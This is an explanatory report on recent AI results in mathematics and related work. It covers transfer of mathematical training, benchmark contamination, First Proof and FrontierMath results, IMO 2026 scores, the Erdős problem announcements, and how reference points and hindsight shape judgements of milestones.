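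Huan and colleagues also compared how likely each copy was to use particular words before and after training. Reinforcement changed these probabilities much less than imitation did, and mainly for logical words such as "but" and "so". Imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement may therefore do better partly by preserving existing abilities rather than teaching new ones.

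The experiment is equally good evidence that mathematical training can carry over to other work and that it sometimes does harm. Two models with similar mathematics scores can differ greatly on other tasks, so the score alone does not show whether the training carried over. OpenAI credited its 2025 olympiad gold to general-purpose reinforcement learning, and these results make it more plausible that such training explains wider ability. But Huan and colleagues used a fairly small model and questions with short answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models that now prove theorems.

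### Leaked questions and training for the test

A score can also fail to carry over because training fitted the model too closely to one test. Contamination is the clearest case, but developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using any of its questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that some developers choose training examples very similar to the software repairs in SWE-bench. A model trained this way might have trouble with other kinds of repairs.

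Branford and Kraft give two examples of how hard it is for outsiders to check benchmark scores. OpenAI helped pay for the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public learned this only when the company announced its score. OpenAI had promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally. The funding was a conflict of interest, though not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. In the stronger example, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" its Llama 4 results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the abilities that the scores suggested.

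Zhu built a price index from benchmark scores, then recalculated it without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the index shifted by 0.49 logarithmic units a year, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination can therefore distort estimates of how fast AI is improving even when it barely affects how the models rank.

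### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) used unpublished research questions to guard against leaked answers. In the first round, it kept the mathematicians' own answers encrypted for a short time while people tried the questions.

Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that the best public models proved only two of the ten statements in the organisers' own tests for the first round. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google together solved as many as eight, at least partially. The difference might have come from better models, better software around them, or help from people. OpenAI said that for some problems people had selected the best of a few attempts.

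For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They agreed not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless the service kept no data.
2. The organisers tried the problems on several public models and dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published results. None of these models solved any of the ten problems finally chosen.
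3. Four systems had 24 hours to solve all ten problems, with one attempt and no human help.
4. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless, or if any errors were so easy to fix that nobody would need to check the correction.

According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The four systems together solved seven problems. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven and that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, solved four or five.

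Unpublished answers rule out simple recall, but the models may still have been trained on something very similar. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. He had worked on the original for about four years, on and off, but thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and several solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him. Adapting a proof is useful, but it is much easier than finding the original.

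Problem 5, about random processes, is better evidence of wider ability. One system solved it with an approach that was different from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. The contributors had needed four or five weeks and a team with the right mix of knowledge. But no system made substantial progress on problem 4, in geometry, which had taken Larry Guth about a third of his working time for two weeks. Even within research mathematics, the time a person needs to solve a problem is evidently a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model.

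By October, the best systems had improved. First Proof (2026) announced that in the third round, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each solved two more than the equivalent system in the previous round. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another system, MerLean, solved only four.

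First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists ProofCouncil and MerLean as both using GPT-6 Astra together with other models. The score therefore depends heavily on the software around a model and on how much is spent. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, whereas the run with GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36.

The third round also tested whether scores on general benchmarks carry over to research mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that models whose weights anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The system built on Kimi K3, one of these downloadable models, solved none of the ten problems in First Proof. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which was at least six months older than Kimi K3.

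Tuning to public benchmarks could explain this gap, but so could the length of the proofs. As with long programs, every step has to be right. If a proof has ten difficult steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 60% of such proofs, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 11%.

Ten problems are also too few for precise comparisons. If they were a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%.

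First Proof shows that success in mathematics carries over to unpublished research problems, at least for the best systems. It does not test other parts of a mathematician's work. Abouzaid and colleagues said they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Washington Post that the weakness he saw in current models was understanding why a piece of work was worth doing (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

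### From test scores to paid work

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with professionals on real freelance projects. People judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months earlier, so at that time being excellent at mathematics did not imply being competent at freelance work.

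Results had changed considerably thirteen months later, when Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3% of the projects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21%, although a month earlier it had solved seven of the ten research problems in First Proof. A mathematician who could solve that many would probably have trouble with many of the freelance projects too, since few people are trained in both kinds of work. Still, the comparison shows that a model's score on one of these tests is a poor guide to its score on the other.

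The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% may have happened because general ability eventually carries over to practical work, or because companies trained their models directly for that work. Both explanations fit equally well, and the index cannot distinguish between them because it records only the result.

Programming allows a closer comparison because automatic tests and human reviewers can check the same code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

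METR followed this up in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using code by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for maintainers also rejecting some human work.

The agents may still have been able to write acceptable code. A human programmer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, but these agents had only one chance. They are also well behind the models of late 2026. The test's limitation remains relevant, though, because automatic checks cover what a program does, while a maintainer also cares whether other people can read and extend it.

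### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from repeating Huan and colleagues' experiment with a leading model. A company could give one copy of the model extra training in mathematics and another copy the same amount of training on a broad mixture of ordinary material. Both copies would then attempt freelance projects, software repairs and unpublished questions from other sciences. If the copy trained on mathematics did better on these, the company would have shown that mathematical training improves other abilities. If it did better only in mathematics, a proof of a famous theorem would be much weaker evidence of general capability.

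The tests would need to be large. If both copies had a true success rate of 21% on freelance projects and each attempted 200 of them, their measured rates would still differ by five percentage points or more about one time in five by chance. The company would also have to choose the tests before training. Otherwise, it could report only those on which the mathematical copy happened to improve.

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on closed models, but they can improve the comparisons. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws conjectures at random from recent papers to avoid a favourable choice of problems. Researchers could likewise draw a random sample of recent paid tasks, keep them private, and ask forecasters to predict each new model's success on them from its mathematics scores alone. They could then compare those predictions with ones based only on the model's release date. If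 the mathematics scores predicted success no better than release dates did, their correlation with practical ability would mostly reflect newer models being better at both.

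## How the point of comparison changes the verdict

Two people can agree on how a system works and what it can do, yet disagree about whether it is impressive, because they compare it with different things. The 2022 debate about AlphaCode is an example. Aaronson's blog post *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English* lists the critics' points. AlphaCode wrote a million candidate programs for each problem and discarded nearly all of them. It had trained on millions of solutions, it solved only about a third of the problems, and it worked only on programming contests. Aaronson accepted all of this and still called the system "absolutely astounding".

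He compared it with the AI of 20 to 25 years earlier, when he was a student. By that standard, he wrote that "a dog is now holding meaningful conversations in English" and people were complaining about its grammar.

One problem that impressed him hides a set of equations in a story about singers. With four singers, the first two equations are:

- *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + 4*x*₄ = *b*₁
- 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + 3*x*₄ = *b*₂

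The multipliers shift one place with each further equation. The program receives the *b*s and must find positive whole numbers for the *x*s, or report that there are none. The textbook method works, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of singers. A quicker method starts by adding all four equations, which gives ten times the sum of the *x*s, so the program can calculate that sum, *S*. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *S* − 4*x*₁, which gives *x*₁, and the other unknowns follow in the same way. AlphaCode found a solution whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of singers.

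Davis also called AlphaCode astonishing, but he compared it with a second-year computer science student, who has to write programs of about 200 lines. He chose a human standard in response to a headline that the system was as good as an average human programmer, which DeepMind had never claimed.

Aaronson later added an update conceding Davis's main technical point, after a colleague suggested that the number of candidates might grow exponentially with the length of the program. He compared AlphaCode to today's error-prone quantum computers, which do something remarkable but lose more of the signal with every operation, and accepted that this limited how long the programs could be. He did not withdraw his verdict, and had no need to, because the limit does not change how far AI had come since his student days.

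But the two comparisons suggest different forecasts. Someone who looks at how far AI has come may expect it to keep improving, while someone who looks at how far it has left to go may expect it to stall. In this case the first forecast was more accurate. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had reached a contest rating comparable to those of elite human programmers, without strategies written specially for contests.

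Past progress can also be a misleading point of comparison. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled being impressed about ten years earlier, when IBM's Watson beat the best players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. When he wrote, IBM had just sold the Watson division for what he described as a fraction of its investment.

### One result against several standards

"Impressive" is like "tall", in that it means little without a comparison. A tall child may be shorter than a short adult. The standard against which someone compares a result is called a reference point, and AlphaCode's rank depends heavily on which one they choose:

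| Reference point | How AlphaCode compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI of 20 to 25 years earlier | Nothing similar existed | Astounding |
| The average person | Most people cannot program | Far ahead |
| The average contestant | 54.3% of participants did better | Slightly behind |
| A second-year student | Programs of 200 lines seemed out of reach | Well behind |
| DeepMind's own claims | The company had not claimed to match the average programmer | As promised |
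| The headline | It had promised an average programmer | Disappointing |
| Other news at the time | OpenAI had announced a system that solved olympiad problems | Second best, for one reader |

The reader in the last row thought OpenAI's system was closer to how people think. Aaronson replied that people had to translate each problem into formal language for it, whereas AlphaCode read plain English.

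The right standard depends on what somebody wants to know. An employer deciding whether to use a system needs to compare it with the people who do the job now. One of Aaronson's readers wrote that he didn't care about the million candidates, as long as the computer found a valid solution in less time and with less energy than a person. Somebody judging a company's honesty should compare the system with what the company promised. Comparing it with last month's news is the least useful, because the verdict then depends on when another company happened to announce something.

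Many arguments about milestones would be shorter if people named their reference points. Aaronson and Davis named theirs, so it is easy to see that they hardly contradict each other.

### Gains, losses and hindsight

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which reference points affect people's choices about money. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing, and 84% took the certain 500. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% took the gamble.

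Both groups had the same choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. They chose differently because the first group saw possible gains and the second saw possible losses. This is called reference dependence, which means that people judge an outcome by how it differs from a starting point, as well as by what they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky also found that losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, and in 1992 they estimated that losses weigh a little over twice as much.

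Suppose last year's best AI system could do 50% of the tasks in some job, a company promised 90% for this year, and the new system does 70%. That is a gain of 20 points over last year but a loss of 20 points against the promise. If losses outweighed gains here as much as they do with money, people who had believed the promise would be about twice as disappointed as people comparing the system with last year's would be pleased.

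Prospect theory may not apply to judgments of AI milestones. Kahneman and Tversky studied choices between sums of money, and extending their theory to opinions about machines is an inference. The theory also does not specify which reference point a person will use or how quickly they will get used to a new one, so anyone who picks the reference point after hearing the reaction can explain enthusiasm and boredom equally well.

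Hindsight bias is a different effect, in which people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People read a description and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%, even though Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the rest of the description.

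Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to estimate the chances of various events. People later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

If people's memories of AI forecasts work in the same way, a milestone will soon seem less surprising than it was. This is again an inference, but a smaller one, because Fischhoff and Beyth studied forecasts of real news events. Hindsight bias is also hard to diagnose in any one person. The forum participant who wrote in July 2025 that an olympiad gold had obviously been coming sounds like an example, but that person had earlier bet on a gold in a prediction market.

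Reference dependence can make people less impressed even when they remember exactly what they used to think. Hindsight bias, by contrast, changes what they remember, so a critic who has raised the standard may sincerely deny having done so.

### Traits that seem more human after news about AI

Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants to test whether news about AI changes people's idea of human nature. The two psychologists became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they noticed that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

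They drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using logic and language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others.

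About 800 people then took part in the main test. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In a later study, merely mentioning advances in AI had the same effect. Other studies tested whether the effect might come from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

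The psychologists had also expected people who read about AI to give lower ratings to the abilities it shares with humans, but these participants considered logic just as essential to being human as the others did. They only gave more weight to other things. This makes the study hard to cite as proof that critics move the goalposts, because the usual accusation is that people stop valuing an ability once a machine has it.

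Participants were also rating what makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent. A person can think, without contradiction, that love is central to being human and that a machine with no feelings is intelligent. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment also has a good chance of detecting an average shift as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in a conversation.

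Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they later asked whether people who use such tools every day would still react in this way. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), a smaller study, partly answers this question. Participants read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. According to a summary of the paper by pilyoung, the 133 participants then rated their own ability to act and feel more highly, but considered such abilities less unique to humans. This does not contradict the earlier study, since people may find an attribute more essential and less unique at the same time. But it suggests that some people respond to AI by accepting that humans are less distinctive than they had thought.

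Research on art has found something closer to a change in the standard itself. In an experiment in *Moving the Goal Posts*, some people judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one. Compared with people who had seen only human work, they judged the human-made sculpture with more weight on criteria that apply less well to AI. The study also found a similar change in art forums and reviews after ChatGPT's release, though many other things changed in those years too.

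People also rate the same work lower when they think a machine made it. *Defending humankind* found this for art in four experiments with 1,708 participants, and the effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reported a similar effect for writing, which persisted through about two years of experiments. The researchers attributed this to authenticity, which may matter much less for a proof than for a poem.

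### Credit for plans and credit for results

Experiments with mazes suggest that many people care about method even when nothing threatens them. This is evidence that critics don't discount machine results only out of defensiveness.

In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed people short films of a cartoon mouse looking for food in a maze. The mouse did not know where the food was, so an intelligent mouse would search the rooms in an efficient order. Sometimes an efficient mouse found the food at once, and sometimes it had to search everywhere. Other mice went straight to the food on what looked like a lucky hunch. Viewers rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

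In the first experiment, 12 people rated efficient mice 4.7 when they were lucky and 4.6 when they were not. They rated mice that followed a lucky hunch 3.9. The 30 online participants in the second experiment were more divided. Nineteen judged mainly by strategy and did not distinguish between lucky and unlucky efficient mice. The other 11 rated the lucky ones about 1.5 points higher. With so few people, those proportions are very rough.

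The same group's later paper, *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), reported three more experiments. People used both the plan and the outcome, and credited a good plan even when they didn't see how it turned out. The weight they gave each was related to their tendency to think twice about a first impression. The researchers concluded that people fall back on the outcome when they lack context or the mental effort is too great. A newspaper reader usually learns that a machine won but very little about how. That reader might therefore judge by the outcome while a specialist judges by the method, though nobody tested this with news about AI.

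In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) made each program's method visible by showing its code. They taught people a simple programming language, then showed them videos of pairs of programs steering a robot through the same maze, with the code alongside. The programs in each pair differed in only one respect, and participants had to choose the better one. The idea for the study came partly from Block's machine that answers from a list.

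| Difference between the programs | Preferred the predicted program, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One reached the goal in fewer steps | 96% | 88% |
| One had shorter code | 89% | 66% |
| One would solve more of the other possible mazes | 62% | 62% |

In the pairs on the bottom row, the two robots behaved identically on screen, so people judging only by behaviour would have had to guess, and about 50% would have chosen each program. Participants did prefer the more general program, but only modestly. When the researchers asked another group directly which program would solve more mazes, only 63% chose correctly. Many participants may therefore have valued generality but been unable to recognise it in the code.

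These results support the critics on one point. People discount a narrow method even when judging a cartoon robot, which threatens nobody's sense of being special. But the results can't show that any particular critic of AlphaGo or AlphaCode was consistent.

### Three olympiads

People can compare AI results on similar International Mathematical Olympiad tests over three years. The best AI score rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported full marks, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0.

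The human cutoff for gold also changed, from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Medals depend on rank, so the lower cutoff suggests that strong contestants found the 2026 paper harder. If so, the rise in the machines' scores from 35 to 42 may understate their improvement.

The two systems scored full marks, 42 points, which put them far above a typical contestant in 2026 and level with the best. Of the 666 contestants, 349 won medals, so the contestant in the middle of the ranking earned a bronze. Seven students also scored 42.

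Other systems had reached 42 points too, but with a different kind of marking. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more systems: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and one from the start-up Axiom Math. As The Straits Times reported, he said that all four got full marks. Jurnalul (2026) pointed out that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent, although only two had gone through official marking:

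| | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | The four systems Das tested |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The companies, under the organisers' conditions | Das |
| Who marked the proofs | The olympiad's organisers | AI agents based on Claude |
| Human help | Forbidden, including choosing among several solutions | No official rules applied |

Claude-based agents are not independent markers of a Claude model's proofs, because they may overlook the kinds of mistake they would make themselves. Grading errors can also make a reported score of 42 too high but never too low, since 42 is the maximum. If a faulty proof receives seven points by mistake, for example, a 35 becomes a 42. Das's results may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence than the official ones.

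Official marking confirms that the proofs were correct but doesn't show how much work went into them. Asharq Al-Awsat noted that the two companies had not published enough about their computing resources or number of attempts for outsiders to compare the systems.

News reports judged the same 42-point score differently depending on what they compared it with. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) announced in its title that AI had won the olympiad. Asharq Al-Awsat corrected that idea, noting that the systems were not official competitors and that it was wrong to call them better than all humans when seven students had the same score. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, compared the result with the previous year's score of 35. KultureGeek's *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques*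 (2026) compared it with other AI systems' scores and found the year's achievement collective rather than exceptional.

A handful of articles cannot establish that surprise is fading. Das wrote that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math", but the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal called the result a historic moment, and Jurnalul wrote that a barrier had finally been broken. Several of the articles repeat the same quotations, so they are not independent reactions. Editors also like to report a first, whether or not it surprises them. Measuring a decline would require comparable samples of coverage from all three years or, better, forecasts that the same people made before each contest.

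One reference point went out of date within months. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat tempered the news by citing a study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The newspaper's caution was reasonable, but readers who remembered only the comparison would soon have had the wrong idea of what AI could do.

### Telling a moved standard from a changed mind

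*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two possible reasons why people replace a respected test after a machine passes it. They may be redefining intelligence to exclude the machine, or they may have learned something about intelligence. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 favours a comparison with false summits, where a climber reaches what looked like the top of a mountain and sees a higher point behind it. The climber had misjudged where the summit was, and nobody had moved it.

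A third possibility is that people stop valuing an ability because machines can do it easily. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how calculators made perfect arithmetic less prized in people and less common in intelligence tests. This happened because being good at arithmetic had become less useful for a person, not because anyone had discovered that it requires no thought. The lower value applied to people and machines alike.

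An experiment could help to separate an excuse from a discovery. Researchers would tell people about an unfamiliar contest and an AI system that had entered it, then ask how much intelligence the contest requires, on a scale from 0 to 10. They would decide at random what each person read about the system. With invented ratings, the two explanations predict the following:

| What participants read | If people learn from the result | If people make excuses |
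|---|---|---|
| The system failed | 8 | 8 |
| It won, and can do many other things | 8 | 5 |
| It won, and can do nothing else | 5 | 5 |

The middle row matters most because people who lower their rating there have no evidence that a narrow system can win, so the win itself must have changed their standard. Another group could read about a human champion who can do nothing else. If people lower their rating of the contest only when the narrow champion is a machine, they are applying a double standard.

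Surveys could track how researchers' actual opinions change over time. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) recorded which criteria researchers considered relevant to intelligence about two years after ChatGPT appeared, when most of them did not consider current systems intelligent. Asking the same researchers again after the proofs of 2026 would show whether their criteria had changed. Asking different researchers would be less informative, because new people keep joining the field.

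The survey could also ask them to rate one old result, such as AlphaCode's, against two fixed comparisons, the AI of 2000 and a professional programmer. If those ratings stayed the same while people called the result less and less impressive, their reference point would have changed without changing their view of what AlphaCode did.

Finally, a real change of mind should affect what people predict. Suppose a critic decides, after a machine gets full marks, that olympiad problems were never a good test of mathematical ability. The critic should then raise their forecast of how well the machine will do at research only a little. If they raise it as much as everyone else does, they are still treating the olympiad as a good test.

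## How experts, laboratories, the press and the public rate milestones

Few people can follow a research proof, so most rely on others to tell them how much a mathematical milestone matters. Typically a company or researcher announces a result, specialists check it, other experts comment on it, and journalists report what the experts said. Members of the public form their opinions last, if the news reaches them.

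Some results are quick to check. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on X that he, two other people and Claude had found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, so the post gave readers everything they needed to confirm the result. Nechita (2026) wrote in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues seemed annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics", but Nechita found it "pretty cool". Most results take longer to check, and a company that announces one too early can embarrass itself.

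### Ten problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed. He started it in 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. AI companies later realised they could use the list as a benchmark, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

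In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts and Bloom's reply. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

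In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "fuzzier". But people had misdescribed the result, and that mistake was poor evidence of how fast the models were improving. Finding ten solutions that a specialist had missed is also useful, though much less impressive than solving ten open problems.

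People outside the companies also mistook solved problems for open ones. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

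### The unit distance result

The disproof that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 was a much stronger result. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős found a grid that does slightly better, with the number of pairs growing as *n* to a power that is above 1 but shrinks towards 1 as *n* increases. He conjectured that the power must always shrink in this way.

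OpenAI's model found arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the power can be 1.014. According to ScienceAlert, Sawin's arrangements beat the grid only once the number of points reaches about 1 followed by two million zeros. The improvement is therefore possible in principle, but nobody could draw an arrangement that beats the grid.

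The two announcements differed in every respect that matters for judging them:

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Published solutions that Bloom had missed | A new disproof built from known techniques |
| Earlier human effort | Other people had already solved the problems | Decades of work, mostly on trying to prove the conjecture |
| Autonomy | The model searched the literature | The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the writing |
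| Checking | Bloom corrected the claim after it was public | Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement |

Sellke, who had posted before Weil, was one of two people at OpenAI who asked Daniel Litt to check the new proof. Litt and eight other mathematicians, including Bloom, then wrote a companion paper with a simpler version of the argument and their own assessments.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains conflicting views on how hard the problem had been. Noga Alon of Princeton thought every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had considered it. Bloom had put it on his list of top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement, but he wrote that people had probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the experts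 who studied the AI's disproof could have found one themselves in a similar amount of time if they had been asked to look for one a month earlier.

Nobody can test Wood's claim now. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to find a counterexample and failed, and he warned that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Even if Wood was right, no one had assembled such a group, and pursuing an unpopular idea was part of the model's achievement.

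According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

### Gowers's verdict and his measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave the best-known judgement of the May result. He wrote that he would have recommended accepting the paper "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and he had been asked for a quick opinion. He added that no previous AI proof had come close to that standard.

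Gowers also wrote that he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Tsimerman, who does know the field, said he would accept it for any journal. Two months later, on the day he received his Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced he was leaving academia to work for OpenAI. His move does not make his earlier judgement wrong, and Alon, Litt and others also praised the result.

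When Gowers first heard the news on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this was what had happened.

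To explain his relief, Gowers described a way of measuring difficulty that he had discussed with colleagues. Suppose an expert could complete a proof if given a short hint. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible hint of that length. If the hint is *k* bits long and completing the proof with it takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. Choosing whether to look for a proof or a counterexample takes one bit. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit hints and about a trillion possible 40-bit hints, so needing a few more hints can make a proof far harder to find.

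Gowers guessed that an expert would need only a few hints to find the unit distance disproof, such as to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. He thought a related theorem that Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved would need many more, because its proof depended on several surprising ideas. He called this wild speculation. He expected AI to move beyond proofs that need few hints, and predicted that it would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

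The Indian Express and ScienceAlert both repeated Gowers's praise, but neither mentioned his relief. ScienceAlert's writer, the mathematician Melissa Lee, explained that an expert might have reached the proof with a few hints. The Indian Express quoted Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who said the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

A few prominent mathematicians may not represent the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects mathematicians' public comments on AI and warns against treating them as an estimate of what the whole community thinks.

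### Grading problems before anyone solves them

An expert who already knows that a machine has solved a problem may judge the problem differently. Epoch AI tried to avoid this with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems graded in advance. It introduced a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026 and called it "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of those problems. The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the end of July.

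The mathematicians who contributed the first problems also rated them. Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, later joined as an editorial board that reviews submissions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers, and the pilot gave an example of each:

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It would settle a question at least ten years old that two independent teams had worked on | Construct certain networks that avoid a given pattern |
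| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | Construct a family of surfaces with as many singular points as desired |
| Major advance | A typical specialist in a broad area would probably learn at least the outline | Find an equation of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular kind of symmetry, called M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it | Find a method to tell whether a knot has an unknotting number of one |

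When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one. It also listed in advance the reasons it might discount a solution, such as a large human contribution, an overlooked earlier result or a massive conventional search.

By August 2026, people and AI systems had solved problems in the first three tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one in the "moderately interesting" tier after Barreto and Price prompted it, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that three other models could sometimes solve it too. In July, David Turturean used AI to solve a problem in the "solid result" tier. *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (highlearningrate newsletter, 2026) reported that Epoch AI counted it as solved after Turturean and David Roe, who had proposed the problem, wrote out a full proof. In August, a team found an equation for M₂₃ with help from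 AI, solving a problem in the "major advance" tier.

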